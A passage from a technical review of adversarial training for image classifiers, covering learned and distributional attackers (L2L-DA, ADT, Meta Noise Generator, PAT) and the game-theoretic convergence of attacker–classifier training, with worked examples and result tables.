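where $\delta_z$ and $\delta_{z'}$ are the perturbations that the generator makes for the same image from two noise vectors. Dividing by the distance between the noise vectors avoids demanding very different outputs from nearly identical noise. The code sets λ to 0.02 on MNIST, 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so the right balance evidently depends on the dataset.

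A generator can increase a distance between perturbations without finding new weaknesses. Add a third input with a weight of zero to the earlier linear classifier. The perturbations (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1) and (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) are far apart, yet both attack the same two weights, and training on both teaches the classifier nothing extra. *NAG* (2017), which trains a generator only to attack a fixed classifier, avoids this by measuring distance in the classifier's internal features:

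$$L_d = -\sum_{n} d\big(h(x_n+\delta_n),\,h(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

Here $h$ gives the features at one layer, and $\delta_n$ and $\delta_{n'}$ are two perturbations from the same batch, both added to the same image. Minimizing $L_d$ pushes the features of the two perturbed images apart, so changing pixels that the classifier ignores does not reduce the loss. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses nearly the same loss for the same reason, to stop a generator from producing only one strong perturbation.

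Jang and colleagues report that L2L-DA made classifiers more robust than earlier methods did on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under both white-box and black-box attacks. According to their code page, they chose when to stop training based on performance on the test images, which tends to make the reported accuracy too high. Baytaş and Deb describe L2L-DA as more robust than L2L but worse than the best methods in both robust and clean accuracy.

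The code also includes a demanding test of the finished classifier. It freezes the classifier and trains the generator against it for another 48,000 steps before attacking. This gives the generator time to adapt to the fixed classifier, much like Wang and Yu's test with a newly trained attacker.

### A distribution with an entropy term

L2L-DA rewards the distance between pairs of samples. Dong and colleagues instead made the whole distribution of perturbations the object of the search. In adversarial distributional training, or ADT, the inner problem looks for a distribution p over the perturbations within the budget:

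$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p)\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[\log p(\delta)\big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is high when p spreads its probability widely and low when p concentrates it. Without this term, the search would gain nothing from using a distribution. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so

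$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

The two sides are equal when p puts all its weight on a worst perturbation. In the earlier example, outputting A with probability q gives an expected loss of 2.9 + 0.1q, which is highest at q = 1. The attacker is then deterministic, and ADT reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

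With the entropy term, and no restriction on the shape of p, the best distribution is

$$p^*(\delta) \propto \exp\big(L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)/\lambda\big)$$

so perturbations with a higher loss are more probable, but others keep some weight. In the example, A is exp(0.1/λ) times as probable as B. With λ = 1 the attacker picks A 52% of the time, with λ = 0.1 it picks A 73% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always picks A.

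Dong and colleagues use λ = 0.01, but this value has a different effect on images because their entropy formula sums over every colour value. For a narrow distribution on a CIFAR-10 image, doubling the spread of all 3,072 values would raise λ times the entropy by about 21, far more than a typical cross-entropy loss. Training would then make the distribution wide, and it would attack poorly. Their learned distributions attack about as well as PGD, so the code probably averages the entropy over the values instead of summing it.

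The entropy does not depend on θ, so the classifier lowers its average loss on samples from p. Dong and colleagues justified this step by extending Danskin's theorem from single perturbations to distributions. Their proof requires densities that are bounded and do not change too sharply.

### Two ways to generate the distribution

The simplest version of ADT fits a mean and a spread for every colour value of each image from scratch, without an attacker network. It takes seven gradient steps with five samples per step, or 35 classifier gradients per image, compared with seven for the PGD training that Dong and colleagues use as their baseline. Two other versions use a generator shared across images.

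One generator outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each colour value, and the perturbation is

$$\delta = \epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r), \qquad r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

All the randomness is in r, so the gradient of the loss can pass through δ to μ and σ and on into the generator. Training uses one sample per image. The entropy has an exact formula, and each colour value contributes the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 + \log\sigma + \log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big) + \text{constants}$$

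The log σ part rewards a wider spread. The tanh part penalizes values close to the edge of the budget, falling from 0 when μ + σr is 0 to about −4.6 when μ + σr is 3. This works against the attack to some extent, since the worst perturbation of a linear classifier puts every value at the edge. But 1 − tanh² is also the slope of the tanh, so the entropy term keeps outputs away from the flat ends, where an attacker relearns slowly. This helps the generator adapt when the classifier changes.

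A Gaussian squeezed through a tanh may be the wrong shape for the real set of adversarial perturbations, which may form several separate clusters. The other generator therefore outputs δ directly from the image and 64 random numbers z, each between −1 and 1. It can represent much more varied distributions, but it provides only samples, with no formula for their probability, so Dong and colleagues cannot compute the entropy. They maximize a lower bound on it instead:

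$$\mathcal{H}(p) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log q_\psi(z\mid \delta_z)\big] + c$$

Here $q_\psi$ is a third network, which predicts the noise z from the perturbation the generator made with it. If the generator does not use z, every z gives the same perturbation and $q_\psi$ can only guess. The bound rises when different values of z give perturbations distinct enough for $q_\psi$ to recover z.

The bound comes from writing the information that z and δ share in two ways:

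$$\mathcal{H}(\delta)-\mathcal{H}(\delta\mid z) = \mathcal{H}(z)-\mathcal{H}(z\mid\delta)$$

The entropy of z is fixed, and Dong and colleagues also fix $\mathcal{H}(\delta\mid z)$ by treating each output as a very narrow Gaussian of constant width. Raising the entropy of δ then requires making z easier to predict from δ. An imperfect predictor $q_\psi$ can only underestimate how predictable z is. A weakness is that the generator could, in principle, make z predictable to $q_\psi$ by encoding it in faint details that hardly change the attack. Dong and colleagues also cannot prove that this version meets the conditions of their theorem.

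Both generators receive the clean image, the classifier's gradient at that image, and its gradient at the image after an FGSM step. Dong and colleagues added the gradients because Jiang and colleagues had poor results with an attacker that received only the image.

### ADT's results against PGD training

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a wide residual network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack that Dong and colleagues ran, including two that the table leaves out. They could not reproduce L2L's published results, so the L2L row comes from their own training setup, with the same classifier and generator networks as ADT.

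| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 86.91% | 58.30% | 50.03% | 49.40% | 50.23% | 48.26% |
| ADT, no generator | 86.89% | 60.41% | 52.18% | 51.69% | 52.49% | 50.56% |
| ADT, generator outputs mean and spread | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.95% | 51.26% | 51.75% | 50.04% |
| ADT, generator outputs samples | 88.00% | 64.89% | 52.28% | 51.23% | 52.65% | 49.81% |
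| L2L, one perturbation | 88.15% | 65.50% | 48.55% | 47.14% | 49.22% | not given |

Both generator versions beat PGD training by about two points under PGD-20 and by 1.5 to 2.4 points under CW, and their clean accuracy was slightly higher. On CIFAR-100, PGD training reached 25.71% accuracy under PGD-20 and 25.80% under CW. The mean-and-spread generator reached 29.01% and 28.78%, and the sampling generator reached 29.40% and 28.76%. On SVHN, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the generators led by one to two points.

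The generators' lead on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the baseline. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better PGD training recipe, which used early stopping and a more suitable weight decay. PGD training then reached 54.52% accuracy under PGD-20 and 54.20% under PGD-100, compared with 54.88% and 54.58% for the mean-and-spread generator and 55.10% and 54.43% for the sampling generator. The better recipe raised PGD training's accuracy by over four points, and the generators added another 0.2 to 0.6 points. Dong and colleagues give no CW results for this comparison.

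ADT also improved TRADES. With the usual weighting, accuracy under CW rose from 53.62% to 54.79% with the mean-and-spread generator and to 54.36% with the sampling generator. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 1.6 and 1.8 points, respectively.

The sampling generator is more flexible than the mean-and-spread generator, but it did not make classifiers clearly more robust. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with it were more robust to CW but less robust when all attacks were counted together, and on SVHN they were less robust. The version without a generator did best overall, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a single network to learn the right region for every image.

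Dong and colleagues tested the attackers by retraining both generators against already-trained classifiers. The generators reduced the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy to 50.46% and 50.36%, close to the 50.03% under PGD-20. They were weaker than PGD against an undefended classifier, leaving over 9% accuracy where PGD left none. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries was less effective than the white-box attacks on every ADT classifier, as expected if ADT does not mask gradients.

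### Noise trained to help the classifier

A network can generate varied perturbations without being an attacker. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) observe that most defenses target one kind of perturbation, such as those that limit the largest change to any pixel. A classifier defended this way may still be vulnerable to perturbations that change a few pixels by a lot. Training on every kind at once would cover them all but multiplies the computation needed to search for perturbations.

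Their Meta Noise Generator adds random noise to an image, and the distribution of the noise depends on the image. So far this resembles ADT, but the two networks learn from opposite signals. An attacker changes φ to raise the current classifier's loss on the perturbation it outputs. The Meta Noise Generator changes φ to lower the loss that the classifier will have on other perturbations, after it has trained on the noise. With a single classifier step of size η, the idea is

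$$\theta'(\phi) = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+g_\phi(x,z)),y\big), \qquad \min_\phi\; \sum_{k} L\big(f_{\theta'(\phi)}(x+\delta_k),y\big)$$

where each $\delta_k$ comes from a different kind of attack. The generator's parameters affect this loss only through θ′, the classifier's parameters after the step. Learning φ therefore means differentiating through a training step, which involves second derivatives.

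Suppose one noise pattern gives a loss of 3.0 now, and training on it leaves the classifier with an average loss of 1.5 across the attacks. A second pattern gives a loss of only 1.0 now, but training on it leaves an average of 1.2. An attacker would output the first pattern because its current loss is higher, while the Meta Noise Generator would output the second because it leaves a lower loss after training. The generator and classifier cooperate, so neither can gain by overpowering the other. LAS-AT took a step toward this approach by adding the updated classifier's loss to its strategy network's score, but that score still rewarded strong attacks.

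Madaan and colleagues combine the noise with a consistency loss, which penalizes the classifier for giving different outputs on the clean, noisy and adversarial versions of an image. They report that the method clearly outperformed the baselines across several kinds of perturbation with little extra computation. Because the noise is not meant to be the worst case, training still requires adversarial examples from ordinary attacks.

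### Sampling without an attacker network

The most recent work on training against a distribution of perturbations uses no second network at all. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, draw altered images x′ from

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; \exp\big(c_2\,L(f_\theta(x'),y)\big)\;\exp\big(-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2\big)$$

The first factor has the same form as the best distribution in ADT, with c₂ in place of 1/λ. The second, a Gaussian centred on the clean image, replaces a hard budget. The method, called PAT, samples from the product using Langevin dynamics. It starts from random pixels, then repeatedly adds a little noise and takes a gradient step that raises the loss and pulls the result towards the clean image. Like PGD, it starts a new search for every image at every training step.

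PAT also has a different aim, which is to improve probabilistic robustness, the probability that a classifier stays correct under random perturbations of a given size. The table compares PAT with PGD training. The noise column gives probabilistic robustness at a noise scale of 0.2, for pixel values from 0 to 1. WRN-50-2 is a wide residual network.

| Dataset and network | Training method | Clean | PGD | CW | Random noise |
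|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 82.00% | 45.80% | 44.94% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 30.51% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD adversarial training | 49.55% | 24.04% | 22.00% | 58.99% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PAT | 49.95% | 17.26% | 15.98% | 67.12% |

PAT was the most robust method against random noise on both datasets and both networks, but it scored about 5 to 15 points lower than PGD training under PGD and CW attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call this drop "nominal" and say it agrees with their theory, which gives less weight to extreme adversarial examples, but it is a large drop for anyone concerned with deliberate attacks.

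The theory explains why robustness to random noise improves. It weights each sample by exp(−c₂L), which exactly cancels the factor that made high-loss samples more common. With enough samples, the weighted gradient therefore approaches the gradient on plain Gaussian noise, as if there were no attack. In practice, PAT replaces c₂ in the weights with a much smaller β, such as 0.001. At that value, a sample with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of 0, so PAT is close to unweighted training on the Langevin samples. Removing the weights lowered robustness to noise by three points on the wide CIFAR-100 network and made almost no difference on the small one. Such small differences in weight could hardly account for three points, so variation between training runs may explain the drop.

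### Whether variety itself helps

ADT's version without a generator gives the clearest evidence that variety has some value of its own. It fits each image separately, so it has no network that could produce one pattern for the whole dataset, and it still beat PGD training by 2.3 points across all attacks. The gain does not seem to come from a stronger search, because an even longer run of the same search left the PGD-trained classifier with 49.97% accuracy, almost the same as under PGD-20. However, with the better training recipe, the lead under PGD-100 was only 0.8 points.

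Variety made more difference to generators. Compared with L2L on the same networks, training with the mean-and-spread generator raised accuracy by 3.4 points under PGD-20, 4.1 under PGD-100 and 2.5 under CW. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy is 8 points lower under PGD-20 than under FGSM, while the L2L classifier's is 17 points lower, so much of what the L2L classifier learned works only against one-step attacks. The drop is 10 points for the classifier trained with the mean-and-spread generator and 13 for the one trained with the sampling generator. This suggests that a classifier can adapt to a generator that gives a single output for each image, and that sampling makes this harder.

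Dong and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 1 with the mean-and-spread generator. Raising λ generally increased entropy and robustness, but robustness fell once λ became too large. This fits the idea that variety helps until it weakens the attack. But λ also controls how strongly the entropy term keeps outputs away from the flat ends of the tanh, so part of the gain may come from the generator learning faster.

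*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) tested variety without a learned attacker, by spreading the starting points of hand-designed attacks more evenly. The resulting adversarial examples had more varied losses on all four classifiers tested. *Batch-in-Batch* interprets this as a sign that the attacks come closer to local maxima, but the wider range could equally mean that some of the attacks got weaker.

Most of the evidence therefore favours the narrower explanation, that variety mainly stops the classifier from adapting to regularities in a generator's perturbations. A direct test would add random noise of a fixed size to L2L's single perturbation during training. If that closed most of the three- or four-point gap between L2L and ADT, the generator would not need to learn a distribution.

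## What the game between attacker and classifier converges to

A learned attacker and its classifier are trained against each other. They may converge to parameters that neither can improve, or they may keep changing in response to each other for as long as training runs. Even if they converge, the classifier may be robust only to the kind of perturbation its attacker can produce.

### Minimax, maximin and saddle points

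Write F(θ, φ) for the average loss on images that the attacker has altered. The game is zero-sum if the classifier changes θ to lower F and the attacker changes φ to raise the same F, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. The outcome can depend on who commits first:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\;\ge\;\max_\phi\min_\theta F(\theta,\phi)$$

If the classifier commits first, the attacker finds the best reply, and the classifier with the lowest loss under that reply is the minimax solution. If the attacker commits first, its best choice is the maximin solution, which gives the highest loss after the classifier's best reply. Moving last is never a disadvantage, so the minimax loss is at least as large as the maximin loss. A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of parameters from which neither side can gain by changing alone. If the game has one, the two losses are equal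 and the order doesn't matter.

Many games have no saddle point. Suppose there are only two classifiers and two attacks, with these losses:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Classifier 2 is the minimax choice because its worst loss is 0.8, while classifier 1's is 0.9. Attack B is the maximin choice because even the better classifier has a loss of 0.3 against it. If the two sides take turns responding to each other, they cycle forever. Attack A beats classifier 2, classifier 1 beats attack A, attack B beats classifier 1, and classifier 2 beats attack B.

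The defender wants the minimax solution because a white-box attacker sees the finished classifier before choosing an attack. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, treat this as a leader-follower game in which the classifier leads. No attacker that the network φ can represent will push the minimax classifier's loss above the minimax value. A classifier that is only the best reply to one attacker lacks this guarantee. Hamm and Mehra note that the guarantee applies only to the global minimax solution, while training deep networks finds local ones.

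### Danskin's theorem and the lagging attacker

To find the minimax solution, the classifier has to lower its loss under the attacker's best reply. For a single image, that is the worst-case loss $\Phi(\theta)=\max_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which this maximum changes when θ moves in a direction d:

$$\Phi'(\theta;d)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\; d\cdot\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

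Here $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, a small step against the gradient at that perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, even though the step treats the perturbation as fixed. Mądry and colleagues drew a broader corollary, that a small step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample.

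A similar case is easy to build. Suppose two perturbations tie for the maximum at θ = (0, 0), with losses

$$L_A = 1+2\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad L_B = 1-\theta_1+\theta_2$$

The gradient at A is (2, 1). A step of size 0.1 against it moves θ to (−0.2, −0.1), which lowers $L_A$ to 0.5 but raises $L_B$ to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. A smaller step also raises it, but by less. Lowering only θ₂ by 0.1 would have lowered both losses to 0.9.

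Latorre and colleagues proposed an algorithm that looks for such a direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it approximates the steepest descent direction using a finite set of adversarial examples for each input. Averaging the gradients at A and B also works here, since the same step size then gives losses of 0.80 and 0.95. Attackers that produce several perturbations for each image may therefore have another benefit. Exact ties are probably rare, but a step of ordinary size can cause the same problem when two losses are merely close. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same image, the runs ended in different places with very similar losses.

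A more basic problem is that a learned attacker's perturbation usually doesn't maximize the loss. Jiang and colleagues warned that the gradient at a poor perturbation can point in the wrong direction.

In the earlier linear classifier example, the weights have just changed from (2, −1) to (2, 1), but the attacker still outputs (−0.1, +0.1). Take an image labelled +1 whose second value is 0.05. The outdated perturbation turns this value into 0.15, so training increases the second weight to raise the margin. The worst perturbation would turn the value into −0.05, in which case a larger second weight reduces the margin, so training should have decreased the weight instead.

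### A game that circles

A saddle point doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Let the classifier have one parameter u and the attacker one parameter v, and let the loss be

$$f(u,v)=uv$$

If v can range from −2 to 2, the worst-case loss for a given u is 2|u|, so the minimax solution is u = 0. The pair (0, 0) is a saddle point. The slope of the loss is u in the attacker's direction and v in the classifier's. With a step size of 0.5, alternating updates are

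$$v\leftarrow v+0.5\,u,\qquad u\leftarrow u-0.5\,v$$

where the classifier's update uses the new v. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0, the pair travels around the saddle point and is nearly back where it began after 12 rounds. The quantity u² + v² + 0.5uv keeps the same value throughout, so the pair never gets closer to the saddle point. If both updates use the old values instead, u² + v² grows by a quarter every round and the pair spirals outward.

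The attacker and classifier circle because the classifier responds only to the current v. While v is positive, the classifier keeps lowering u, even after u drops below zero. The attacker then lowers v until it is negative, and the classifier starts raising u again.

Hamm and Mehra penalize the classifier for leaving the attacker a steep slope to climb. The slope here is u, so the penalty is γu²/2 and the classifier's update becomes

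$$u\leftarrow u-0.5\,(v+\gamma u)$$

| Round | u, no penalty | v, no penalty | u, γ = 1 | v, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 1.03 | −0.36 | 0.53 |
| 6 | −1.02 | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.09 | −1.02 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| 12 | 1.03 | −0.22 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

With the penalty, the circle shrinks by an average factor of $\sqrt{1-0.5\gamma}$ per round, or about 0.71 for γ = 1. When the updates alternate, any small positive γ is enough to make the circle shrink. Hamm and Mehra's algorithm, as printed, computes both updates from the old values, so the circle shrinks only if γ is larger than the attacker's step size. Their experiments used γ = 1, far above the attacker's learning rate of 0.001.

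### Hamm and Mehra's minimax defense

The penalty comes from anticipating the attacker's next move. Suppose the attacker will respond to θ with one gradient step of size σ. Its parameters after the step depend on θ, so the classifier's total derivative has an extra term:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}+\sigma\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\phi}$$

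The added term is the gradient of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\|\partial F/\partial\phi\|^2$, so the developer can add this penalty to the loss and compute the term by ordinary backpropagation. At an interior maximum over φ, ∂F/∂φ is zero and the added term vanishes, which is why Danskin's theorem needs no term for the attacker's response. The added term matters when the attacker has not yet reached that maximum. Wang and Yu's later gradient penalty has the same form.

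Hamm and Mehra first ran the game without any anticipation. They attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, retrained it on an equal mixture of clean and altered images, and attacked the new classifier, repeating this for 80 rounds. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of ε = 0.4 corresponds to 0.2 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where the standard MNIST budget is 0.3. At ε = 0.1, one round of retraining cut the error rate on the original adversarial examples from 44.6% to 1.0%, but the error rate under a new FGSM attack was 43.5%. At ε = 0.4, the classifier from round 80 had an error rate of only 3.1% under a new attack but 68.8% on the examples from round 1, which the round-1 classifier had resisted.

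Training a classifier with a version of the penalty suited to gradient attacks lowered its error rate. Across the FGSM attacks in the comparison, the error rate was at most 2.5% at ε = 0.1 and 22.1% at ε = 0.4, compared with 4.4% and 35.5% for the same training without the penalty.

Hamm and Mehra then built a learned attacker, AttNet, a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 300 units. It receives the image and its correct label, but no gradient. They trained AttNet against the fixed, penalty-trained classifier at ε = 0.3, and it fooled the classifier on every test image, while none of the FGSM attacks had done so on more than 14.4%. They concluded that learned attacks and gradient attacks are different classes of attack. Another possible explanation is that training had made the classifier's gradients a poor guide for single-step attacks, a known result of FGSM training. Their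 comparison did not include a PGD attack, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

The main experiment trained AttNet and a classifier together for 100,000 iterations, either with the penalty (the minimax version) or by plain alternation. It then trained a new AttNet against each finished classifier. The table gives the MNIST error rates.

| ε | Minimax, FGSM | Minimax, AttNet | Alternation, FGSM | Alternation, AttNet |
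|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.9% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 11.6% | 1.8% | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.4 | 7.9% | 36.4% | 33.4% | 89.7% |

The penalty makes little difference at the two smaller budgets, where plain alternation is slightly better under FGSM. At ε = 0.4, a new AttNet fools the alternation-trained classifier on almost all images and the minimax-trained one on about a third. The two procedures also settled at different error rates during training, so they did not find the same solution.

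It is less certain that the penalty worked by anticipating the attacker. In the derivation, the penalty's weight equals the attacker's step size, but Hamm and Mehra used a weight about a thousand times larger than the attacker's learning rate. A penalty that strong could also make the classifier more robust directly, as Wang and Yu's penalty may have done.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty no longer helped, since the minimax classifiers had almost the same error rates as the alternation-trained ones. Neither version's robustness transferred to gradient attacks. With budgets from 0.05 to 0.08, the minimax classifiers had error rates of 23.9% to 26.6% against a new AttNet, close to the 22.2% of an undefended classifier on clean images. Against FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, their error rates were 73.1% to 77.5%, compared with 76.6% to 82.3% for the undefended classifier. Training against AttNet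 had therefore lowered the error rate under FGSM by less than six points at each of these budgets.

The two networks can come close to solving their own game without solving the original min-max problem. The minimax solution over φ protects against perturbations that AttNet can produce, and on CIFAR-10 a small fully connected network evidently couldn't produce the ones that FGSM finds. Hamm and Mehra proposed training against whichever of several attack types, including several kinds of network, is currently strongest, but left this as future work because of the computation it needs.

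### When the order of moves stops mattering

Theorists have answered questions such as whether a saddle point exists and whether simpler versions of the game converge, but none of the theorems below proves that two neural networks trained in turn converge to a minimax solution. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes earlier game-theoretic work on adversarial training as limited to toy models and static players.

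Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, give conditions under which the minimum and maximum can swap places. They train a generator and a classifier together in order to attack other classifiers that they cannot query. Their generator receives the image, the label and random noise, so it defines a distribution over altered images. The swap is valid if

- the loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is
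- the distance that defines the budget is convex
- the generator can be any measurable function that respects the budget
- the set of available classifiers is convex.

The proof treats the game as one between a classifier and a distribution. Because the expected loss is linear in the distribution and convex in the classifier, a classical minimax theorem applies.

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's condition that the set of classifiers be convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of any two members gives another member. Linear classifiers on fixed features form a convex set, as do all measurable functions. Networks of a fixed architecture don't, because the average of two of them generally needs a larger network. Bose and colleagues argue that the theorem is still a useful guide, since networks can approximate any function and form an "almost convex" set, but they leave open whether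 gradient training reaches the equilibrium.

For a linear classifier with a logistic loss, they solve the game exactly. The equilibrium classifier minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\Big]$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is the margin that the worst perturbation removes, which is 0.3 for the weights (2, −1) and a budget of 0.1. If no weight is zero, the best generator always subtracts $y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ and needs no randomness. Bose and colleagues expect that more complex classifiers generally require a random generator.

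Randomness can also create an equilibrium where fixed choices have none. In the table of two classifiers and two attacks, if the defender picks classifier 1 with probability 5/12, the expected loss is 0.55 under either attack. An attacker that chooses A and B equally often also guarantees an expected loss of 0.55, so neither side can do better. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier et al., 2021) proves more generally that if both the classifier and the attacker may randomize, then under a technical assumption the minimax and maximin values are equal and approximate equilibria exist. Several of the learned attackers covered so far are random, but each of them trains a single fixed classifier, so the result doesn't guarantee that their games have a saddle point.

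### When taking turns converges

Ordinary adversarial training can fail to reach a robust equilibrium even when one exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier with a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. Each input value, or feature, has an average of yμ, where y is the label (+1 or −1), and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if |μ| is no larger than the attacker's budget, because the attacker can then move the feature's average to zero or beyond.

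Suppose a feature's average for the label +1 is μ = 0.04, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.1. When the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers the average to −0.06. The classifier retrains on these examples and learns a negative weight. The attacker then raises the average to 0.14, and the classifier returns to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next, though it may become zero. If there are enough such features and the weight penalty is strong enough, the classifier continues to rely on them and training doesn't converge.

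The same game has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives every non-robust feature zero weight. For this to happen, the attacker must move each such feature's average exactly to zero rather than past it. The classifier then has no reason to give the feature a positive or negative weight, and once the weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing its perturbation.

Training can reach this classifier if it accounts for the attacker's response. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has a formula, so the developer can substitute it into the loss and minimize the result directly. Balcan and colleagues show that this produces a robust classifier. Hamm and Mehra's penalty approximates the effect of this substitution. In real training, both sides take small steps instead of fully optimizing each time, as the theorem assumes. Small steps make each reversal milder, but the uv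 game shows that they don't necessarily stop the cycle.

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, avoid cycles by removing the attacker's memory. Their attacker is an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, such as ten steps of gradient ascent, that starts afresh after every classifier update. The classifier then minimizes an ordinary function of its own parameters:

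$$\min_\theta\; f\big(\theta,\mathcal{A}(\theta)\big)$$

In the uv game, an attacker that restarts from v = 0 and takes T steps of size σ ends at v = Tσu. The loss is then Tσu², and gradient descent with a small step takes u straight to zero. The full gradient is 2Tσu, but a classifier that treats v as fixed uses only half of it, Tσu, and converges more slowly. Fiez and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy GAN with one parameter on each side. Training cycled under plain alternation, converged when the opponent was restarted, and converged faster when the gradient also passed through the opponent's steps.

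Their theorem guarantees nearly steady progress to an approximately stationary point, which may not be the global minimum. The number of gradient computations needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the target accuracy. The loss must be bounded and smooth, and the attack's output must change smoothly with θ. For an attack that takes T steps of size η on a general loss, the bound on how fast its output can change with θ is $(1+\eta L)^T$, where L measures the curvature of the loss. This worst-case bound grows exponentially with T, but gradient norms in their MNIST experiments did not.

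The theorem doesn't cover PGD because projection isn't smooth, and the experiments used gradient ascent without projection. On MNIST, classifiers trained with the full gradient were more robust to several attacks than those trained in the standard way.

The theorem does not cover a jointly trained attacker network either, because the network's parameters carry over from one classifier update to the next, so its output depends on the history of training as well as on θ. The theorem could apply to an attacker network retrained from the same starting weights after every classifier update, but this would take far too much computation. It could also apply to a frozen attacker network that receives the classifier's gradient.

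### How closely a network can match the ideal attack

Other results concern the amortization gap. In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) ask whether a network could represent the best perturbation for every input. They describe the ideal attack as a continuous version of PGD. A point starts at the clean input and moves uphill on the loss until it can climb no further. If it reaches the boundary of the perturbation budget, it slides along it. Nearby inputs usually end up at the same peak, so the attack changes smoothly within each region of inputs that share a peak and jumps at the borders between regions.

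Under their assumptions about the loss, a large enough network can approximate this function as closely as desired, except on a small set of inputs near the borders. The required width grows as

$$e^{-d/\omega}$$

where e is the allowed error, d the intrinsic dimension of the data and ω the smoothness of the attack within each region. With d = 20 and ω = 2, halving the error takes about a thousand times the width.

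They also bound how far the worst-case loss of a classifier trained on n examples is from the best possible one. If the classifier and attack functions have the same d and ω, this excess loss falls roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d/\omega)}$. With the same numbers, the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the excess takes 64 times as much data. The theorem covers a pair of networks, but it assumes a near-solution to the minimax problem, with a nearly optimal attacker for every possible classifier. It doesn't show that training reaches such a solution, or that one attacker can stay nearly optimal as the classifier changes.

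Haldar and Song justify training the two networks in turn by treating the minimax problem as equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium. This equivalence requires a saddle point, which the two-by-two game above lacks. In their experiments, joint training reached losses close to those of PGD training, but only on two-dimensional toy datasets and two small regression problems. On two of the toy datasets, the learned attack caused fewer mistakes than PGD did.

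*GENADA* includes an explicit bound on the average amortization gap for a fixed classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\eta^2+\frac{g^2}{2\mu}$$

Here η is how close the best available generator can get to the worst perturbation on every input, and L is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. The remaining error comes from imperfect training. When training stops, the gradient of the generator's objective has size at most g, and μ comes from the assumption that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal generator.

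The proof applies the smoothness inequality in the wrong direction and so omits a term Gη from the bound, where G is the slope of the loss at the worst perturbation. This matters for attacks because G is zero if the worst perturbation lies inside the budget, but usually isn't zero if it lies at the edge.

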